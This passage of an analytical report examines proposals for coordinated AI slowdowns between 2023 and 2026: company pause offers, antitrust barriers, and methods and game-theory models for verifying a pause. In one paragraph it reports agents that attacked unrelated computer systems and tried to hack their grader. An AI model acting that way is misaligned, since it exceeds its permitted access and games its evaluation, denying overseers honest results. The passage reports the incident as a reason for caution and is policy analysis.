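| Russian missile moratorium | Each side's own intelligence | The range of a Russian missile, and what counted as deployment | China, and allies willing to host American missiles | Russia withdrew in August 2025 |
| Pause on energy strikes | No neutral monitor | Which sites it covered and when it began | Units firing near energy sites | Expired in April 2025 |
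| Israel–Hezbollah ceasefire | The Mechanism and UNIFIL | When Israel could strike in self-defence | Hezbollah, Palestinian groups and Iran | Collapsed in March 2026; later truces have not stopped Israeli strikes |
| US–China trade truce | Published rules and affected companies | Whether export controls fell under it | Regulators and courts | In force until 10 January 2027 |

No party in these cases left because it had discovered a secret violation. Hezbollah fired openly, and Moscow cited publicly reported American exercises. Poor monitoring had weakened the arrangements earlier. Doubts about the 9M729 kept Washington from joining the moratorium. In Lebanon, outsiders could seldom check Israel's claims that a target was a Hezbollah site, especially north of the Litani. Inspectors whom both sides trusted might have prevented some strikes there, which would fit the finding that monitored preliminary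 ceasefires tend to last longer. But the Mechanism also shows that information can achieve little when the parties disagree about what it entitles them to do.

All four arrangements had unclear terms, including the one still in force, so vagueness alone can't explain why the others ended. Clearer wording would probably not have saved the missile moratorium, because the United States was planning deployments in Germany that would have met any definition of the term. In Lebanon, the vague self-defence clause may have been necessary to reach an agreement, because Israel would not give up its freedom to strike and no Lebanese government could have openly granted it. The vagueness became a problem later, as Hezbollah absorbed strikes that each government described differently.

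Spoilers explain less than might be expected. The rockets of March 2025, the clearest example of an attack by outsiders, did not end the ceasefire. Hezbollah is difficult to classify. It was an outside spoiler by Stedman's definition because it did not sign, yet its restraint was the main thing Israel was bargaining for. The problem was mainly that Lebanon had promised restraint it could not enforce.

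A change in aims best explains when Russia and Hezbollah abandoned their restraint. Evidence of that change predates their decisions, since Russia already had a new missile in production when it withdrew, and Hezbollah fired only after the attack on Iran. The energy pause is different because the parties' aims did not match at the start.

The trade truce between the United States and China has lasted partly because both governments still want it, but also because it is easier to maintain than the truce between Israel and Hezbollah. A government can stop most of the damage from a trade dispute by lifting a tariff or approving a delayed shipment, and neither side could gain a decisive lead from a few weeks of higher tariffs. Israel and Hezbollah each had to consider whether the other would use a quiet month to prepare an attack, and nobody could undo the strikes that followed.

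## Conditional slowdown offers in AI, 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, no group of AI companies or governments had agreed to slow AI development together. Many people in the industry had said they wanted the option to slow down, and a few had named conditions. Their offers are easier to compare if we treat each as a contract and ask whom it binds, what it would slow, under what condition, who checks, and what ends it.

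The best-known early proposal was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. In March 2023 it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, but the letter was not binding. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that it attracted tens of thousands of signatures but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. This was less hypocritical than it looks, because the letter had asked everyone to pause and nobody else did.

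### Clauses about rivals in company safety policies

Companies were also writing policies on which safeguards they would need before training or releasing more capable models. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, whatever its competitors did. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

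OpenAI adopted a broader exception in April 2025, under which it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

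OpenAI's clause could let the least careful company lower everyone's standards. But a company that keeps costly safeguards after a rival has released the same dangerous capability without them may lose customers without making the public much safer. OpenAI also promised to say publicly when it used the clause. The trigger is fairly clear because everyone can see a release, but OpenAI alone would decide whether the rival's safeguards were comparable.

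The clause is also a weak deterrent, because a careless AI company would lose little if OpenAI weakened its safeguards, and might welcome it. Sundby, by contrast, loses perch when Norby resumes fishing, so it has a reason to avoid provoking Norby.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that no one would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors pressed ahead. Critics thought the company had abandoned its promise just as keeping it might have begun to require sacrifices. Supporters of the change replied that company policies had always been partly a trial run for regulation, a purpose that did not require every commitment to be ironclad.

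### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

Four months later, Anthropic described conditions under which it might pause after all. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process by which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. In a passage that Felstead quotes, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers with models at or near the frontier of capability verifiably did the same.

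This is conditional mutual restraint, but "we expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's behaviour, not a promise. The condition is also demanding, because several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. OpenAI and Google could not meet it by themselves because both are American, so in practice it probably requires a Chinese developer.

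According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued that pausing alone would change who led without creating the wider deliberation that AI needs. It also expected cheating, since training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Anthropic warned that a unilateral slowdown could reduce safety if less cautious developers kept going, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). This describes a prisoner's dilemma, with the added danger that a developer who cheated successfully might keep the lead permanently.

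The essay stated that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, but it left all three open. A competitor could have opened talks about the offer but could not have accepted it as it stood. Felstead still found it striking that a market leader had publicly said it was prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products if its competitors did too.

In July, employees of the leading AI companies issued a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not promise to slow down, and said that each company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone.

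John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. Such knowledge could be very useful if the companies are in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that rivals would like everyone to slow down is not enough, because each company would still gain by continuing.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

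Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on the weekend of 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

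Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the program grading them. He said similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

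His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever other companies did, but left any slowdown to the agreements in the later steps. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

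Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. It remains open how much time is adequate, so a violation is hard to define. A company that spends three weeks testing a model can say it is pacing itself, but a rival that spent three months may disagree.

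Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both backed the call that weekend (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between the major companies but added that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate. Endorsing a call to slow down is also much easier than accepting a specific limit, and the essay had not proposed one.

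Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. The Reagan administration made a similar complaint in 1985, when the Soviet Union proposed a nuclear test moratorium just after finishing a busy series of tests. Amodei said pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which China and companies that are behind might see as a reason to refuse.

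But a company in second place would face suspicion too, since a slowdown would give it time to catch up. We can learn more from the terms of an offer than from the position of the company making it. A leading company that wanted to reassure its rivals could accept a tighter limit than theirs or let them choose the evaluators.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and it would pace the frontier. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be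 built safely.

This statement is hard to reconcile with the June offer. If Anthropic thinks a verified international pause is infeasible, it can repeat the offer without expecting to have to honour it. Amodei would also have much less reason to worry about authoritarian states if they had verifiably paused too, as the June offer required. The two statements can still be consistent, because a company may doubt that a condition will be met but still intend to act if it is.

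### The White House Accord and the China hotline

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. The White House also issued an executive order that day, and the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

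These terms do not require any company to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord may still help prepare for a slowdown, because companies that already admit auditors would find it easier to prove later that they had kept to a limit. Amodei wrote in November that the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The government was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

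That same month, when China's leader visited Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in his second essay. A hotline restrains neither country, but it could help with noise. If a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese computers without instructions, Washington could explain this before Beijing mistook it for an attack. Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation, as the Nottingham players did when their partners claimed an accident.

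| Offer | Whom it binds | What slows | Condition | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Nobody | Training beyond GPT-4 | All main developers join | Unspecified | At least six months pass |
| OpenAI's policy, April 2025 | OpenAI | Models that lack the required safeguards | No rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | OpenAI | Such a release |
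| Anthropic's offer, June 2026 | Anthropic, loosely | Frontier development | Frontier developers in several countries verifiably do the same | A system nobody has built | Unspecified |
| Amodei's first step, September 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing directly | None | Embedded evaluators | Unspecified |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Nothing | None | Company staff, auditors and boards | Unspecified; no law enforces it |

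### Words and conduct, September to December

The companies did not release fewer models after Amodei's first essay. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, and Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, described the company's release schedule as accelerating. Also in November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol.

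Releases are a poor measure of development, though. A model that comes out in November reflects decisions made months earlier, before the September essay. Counting releases also ignores the size of each improvement. Four 5% upgrades compound to about 22%, which is less than one 30% upgrade. Companies also use unreleased models internally, and the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei would happen there. If a pact counted only releases, a company could comply by withholding its best model and using it to build the next one.

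*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic. The team examined employee surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

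The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

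Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) set the finding beside the calls for restraint. The contrast is real, but METR's assessment cannot show whether Anthropic slowed down after 12 September, because it compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose Anthropic had cut its pace by a quarter on the day of the essay, from 2 times the old rate to 1.5 times. Six weeks later, its average for the year would have fallen only to about 1.94 times the old rate, a change far too small for METR to detect. Anthropic would also still have been developing AI 50% faster than in the earlier period, so an outsider could easily have concluded that it was not slowing down. Any pact on pacing would have to specify its baseline period.

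Anthropic had not promised to slow down alone. Its June condition was that others verifiably slow down too, and none had. Its critics can fairly answer that "we must slow the pace" sounds like more than a wish for a treaty, and that the company was free to start slowing down on its own. Amodei had promised only one thing outright, embedded evaluators, and in November he reported that Anthropic had begun working with them.

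There is also a dispute over how openly Anthropic described its own speed. Its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

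METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought by early November that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

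Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so two careful analysts could disagree in good faith about whether a company had passed 2. If a pact allowed rivals to resume once a company passed 2, they would have the same disagreement with far more at stake.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. But the redactions also mean that OpenAI or Google would have to take METR's word for how fast Anthropic was moving.

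The assessment covered only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether the company behaved better or worse than its rivals. A company that lets evaluators in exposes itself to criticism that a more closed one avoids. If critics punish only the companies that let evaluators in, others will have less reason to do the same.

### Why a pact between companies may be illegal

If the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed an agreement to delay their next models by six months, it would resemble a cartel in form. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade".

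Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, and agreements to restrict output are a standard example. If a court classed a coordinated pause that way, the companies could not defend it by arguing that it made the world safer.

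The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that decides on its own to pause, even under public pressure, is fairly safe because it has made no agreement. A formal agreement between companies to pause carries the most risk. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test its models and call for a pause if one proved dangerous. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

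Promises, notice to the others, verification and penalties for cheating all make a pause more likely to hold. Felstead points out that a court would also use them to establish that competitors had made an illegal agreement. The meetings and rules that helped the sugar refiners detect secret discounts also helped the government build its case, and the Supreme Court ruled against the Sugar Institute in 1936.

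Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a good defence. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic where the danger is a catastrophe that would mostly harm people outside the deal. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

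Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents have asked for protection for joint safety work. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he considers such a statute unlikely in the near term. Amodei's proposed speed limits would work the same way for American companies, though they would not bind Chinese ones.

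Felstead does not want a general exemption. The AI industry is already concentrated, and companies that could lawfully agree to delay their products might do so to protect their profits. A narrow exception would have to let them coordinate on safety without letting them divide the market.

### Should one company pause first?

In autumn 2026, the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, criticising a position he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He wrote that its supporters think safety-minded companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, worried employees should quit, and countries should restrict AI on their own, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, 2026).

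Alexander favours a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts it will happen. He therefore wants to protect a fallback, Plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety stay ahead, use their lead to make powerful AI safer, and release it only when less careful companies are about to catch up. A careful company that stopped alone would give up that lead. Decker (2026) makes a similar argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. In Decker's view, a company needs a lead to bear the burden of monitoring and delays, and if the leaders paused now, the companies behind would catch up and take more risks.

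Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that Plan C amounts to racing, because it too has the good side accelerate to stay ahead of the bad. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes a reply in which Alexander said that his first choice was a mutual pause that included governments, and his second was a pause that the most safety-minded companies worked out among themselves. Antitrust law is a particular obstacle to the second choice, which requires an agreement between competitors.

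The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a stronger one, in which a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone, and offers to adapt it later so that others can join. It moves staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them. If other companies do not pause, it resumes training.

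Irving's plan resembles Osgood's opening concession, and the longer the company waits, the more of its lead it gives up. A company six months ahead that paused for two would still be about four months ahead if its rivals kept up their speed. Those two months would come out of the time Plan C reserves for safety work, but the staff would be doing safety work during the pause. How much the company loses depends on whether today's models are good enough to learn from. Amodei thinks they are, which is an argument for Irving's plan, although he rejects a pause.

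The company's lead may be shorter than six months, and if AI is speeding up its own development, a rival could make more than two months' worth of progress during a two-month pause. The other companies might also prefer racing to a mutual pause, as the Reagan administration seems to have preferred to keep testing when Gorbachev stopped alone, and the company would then learn only what it could have guessed without pausing.

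In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would still start with a pause, mainly because of China. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Pausing first would gain time and show Beijing the United States was serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

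Alexander's side seems able to argue that a company that will not pause alone might still promise to pause if others do, since the promise requires nothing of it until they act. Irving disputes that such promises are easier to obtain. A company that makes one is promising to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and companies do not usually act on such evidence.

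Anthropic might promise to pause if OpenAI and Google do. OpenAI might then announce that it has stopped training larger models, and Google might release nothing for three months, while both companies' data centres keep running at full power. The companies could be serving customers or training in secret. Anthropic's board would have to decide whether its condition had been met, with billions of dollars in revenue depending on the answer.

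Irving's company would face a similar question when deciding whether to resume, so the ambiguity remains. But the company would stay paused while its board was undecided, whereas under a conditional promise it would keep training until the evidence was clear.

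## Monitoring an AI slowdown

To know whether its rivals had paused, Anthropic's board would need to find out how those rivals were using their chips and what their researchers were working on. Governments would face the same problem, and a rival government might also have undeclared data centres.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that owners use their declared chips as they claim and checking that nobody has large numbers of undeclared chips.

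### Chips and hidden data centres

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could therefore register new chips at the factory and track them to a declared data centre.

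Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Those would be enough to fill ten very large secret data centres, though they probably belong to many owners.

Inspectors could also search for the buildings. The table uses the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as its unit.

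| H100s or equivalent | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program for analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are also limited, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night too. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state deliberately hid a site, others could not rule out its existence, even if it held 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

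Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on the rule. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Californian research institute MIRI, describes an agreement drafted there that would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably detect only clusters at least 600 times that size, approximately. The same agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, while other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest limit in three days but take about eight years to reach the highest.

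Several sites can also train one model together over a network, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for buildings. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says inspectors could start almost immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras, much as American and Russian inspectors did under the START nuclear treaty.

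Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could fake the location.

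### What the declared chips are doing

A full count of the chips would not show whether they were training a forbidden model. To check, inspectors could require the owner to log every job, and they could rerun randomly chosen parts of the log on a small cluster that both sides trust. They could also use power meters to estimate the chips' total work. If the logged jobs accounted for nearly all of it, too little would be left for a secret training run.

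Small gaps add up, though. If the log accounted for 98% of a month's work by 10,000 H100s, the other 2% would be about 2 × 10^23 calculations, a fifth of the lowest proposed limit. An owner who combined the unexplained calculations from each month could reach that limit in five months.

Engineers could also limit what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips that exchange data freely with one another but share very little with anything outside the group. Such a group can answer customers' questions but cannot efficiently join a large training run. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

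Most of the other technical methods are not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort that included building special hardware and a data centre both sides had checked. Until then, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around monitoring devices in or beside the chips.

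Totals, such as the number of calculations used in training, may also be the wrong thing to measure. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only such figures is probably not enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing, and that some models gain abilities by reasoning for longer when they answer, without more training.

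### Staff and research records

Research is much harder to detect than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips to test which ideas work at scale.

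It would also need skilled researchers, of whom there are perhaps tens of thousands in the world, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including resident auditors, AI programs that review research code, and rewards for whistleblowers. Several have precedents. The American nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and the American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. A less encouraging precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, though none has ever done so.

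As AI systems take over more of the research, there will be fewer people to interview. A state can copy an AI researcher and can hide it far more easily than it could hide a human, although there are fewer legal objections to watching everything an AI researcher does.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes monitoring a slowdown with inspectors instead of new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, where they could read internal messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. The companies already collect most of this information. With that access, inspectors could probably enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research by themselves. The proposal goes well beyond the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has accepted, because these inspectors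 would work for a rival government.

The article concedes that inspectors would see trade secrets, but argues that both states can already steal most of them. This is only a partial answer, because spies get fragments and some get caught, while an inspector with a login could read everything as it was written. If a state could already see that much by spying, it would have little need for inspectors.

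Less intrusive monitoring also reveals sensitive information. Daley warns that even summary reports of chip use could show how often a company runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing base is. Daley adds that a rival could store the data and study it later with better AI. Better analysis would expose more violations but also more secrets, so it might make states less willing to accept monitoring. This is Coe and Vaynman's inspection trade-off, with the added problem that neither side knows what its data will reveal in five years.

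Neutral inspectors might ease that fear, but bilateral treaties seldom use them. Uppsala University (2026) found that 95% of the bilateral treaties in its data relied on the parties' own inspectors, while 47% of the multilateral ones used inspectors from an institution.

The technical reports seldom estimate how quickly a method would work, but a rough idea follows from what each one observes.

| Method | What it would detect | How soon | What a rival would learn | Available now? |
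|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | During construction or early operation | Little from satellites; more from power records | Yes |
| Chip registry | Missing or diverted chips | At the next count | Each side's computing capacity | In part |
| Visits and cameras | Removed chips and tampering | Days with cameras, otherwise the next visit | Layout and security of sites | Yes |
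| Location signals | Chips that have moved | Hours or days | Only a rough location | Not at scale |
| Devices on chips, and reruns of logged jobs | Undeclared training | During the run or soon after | Models and code, if the safeguards fail | No |
| Inspectors inside companies | Forbidden training and research at known companies | Days or weeks | Research methods and plans | Yes, but untried between rivals |
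| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any size | Unpredictable | Little, if the rules limit what staff report | Yes |

Daley writes that a system that detects a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The detection lag has to be shorter than the response window, which depends on how fast a cheat could catch up.

### Gan's agreement clock

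*Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, November 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original gap. Much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader's methods, so it slows down as there is less left to copy.

In a simplified version, suppose the follower starts 100 points behind. Its own research closes 3.4 points of the gap a month, and copying closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if that rate held. With 10 points to go, it gains fewer than five a month, so closing the whole gap takes 12 months.

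Suppose both countries pause but keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. Neither improves its models, so the gap stays the same. But a secret programme that starts later has more computing power, so it catches up faster. This shortens the response window even though both sides have complied so far.

Monitoring has to catch cheating within that window often enough to make it unattractive. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it alone advances without a timely response, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If a follower cheats and is caught in time, both countries race and it gets 1.0. Cheating therefore gains it nothing on average if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. With an average of *m* discoveries a month and a window of *w* months, the chance of at least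 one discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *mw* must be at least 0.383.

As the window shrinks, *m* has to rise. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27*m*, and neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, its gain from a mutual pause compared with a race.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
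| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pact can hold until month 31.8. By then the planned restart at month 36 is too close for a breakout to succeed first, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would need a catch-up time of 13.79 months, but they have only 12 on the first day, so they never start the pact. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after a discovery, the limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

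A follower catches up sooner when the rivals are similar. If it has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it relies on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months. The two cannot form a pact at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost they could begin one, but by Gan's formula it would hold for only about five months.

In this model, cheating also counts as deterred at the minimum level of monitoring, even though a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Gan's condition makes cheating not worth the risk for a government that accepts these payoffs, but it would not reassure anyone who thought the other government might misjudge the payoffs.

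### What Gan assumed

Most of the inputs are assumptions. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan worked backwards from them to conclude that copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan also chose the values for the growth of computing power, the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says there is no evidence on how much each country values survival or winning. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration and should not be used to plan a treaty.

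The shrinking window requires only that computing power keeps growing during the pause and that a secret programme can use it. If the pact also stopped both sides from adding chips, the window would not shrink for this reason, which is an argument for controlling chip production as well as training. The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research. Gan estimates that this would make the pause more valuable to both and extend the pact to month 25.5.

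A more doubtful assumption is that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader after a year, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for coercing the other side.

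The threat to resume racing may not be credible either. The payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both race, but the chance is 80% in the simulation behind the model. At 80%, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and the pact can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

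Gan also leaves out false alarms and the secrets that monitoring exposes. The secrets could matter a great deal here because inspectors who took research methods home would shorten the follower's catch-up time. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader would lengthen that time from 12 months to 14.9. Placing inspectors inside companies might reveal violations sooner but leave less time to respond to the ones they missed.

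### Why other models disagree

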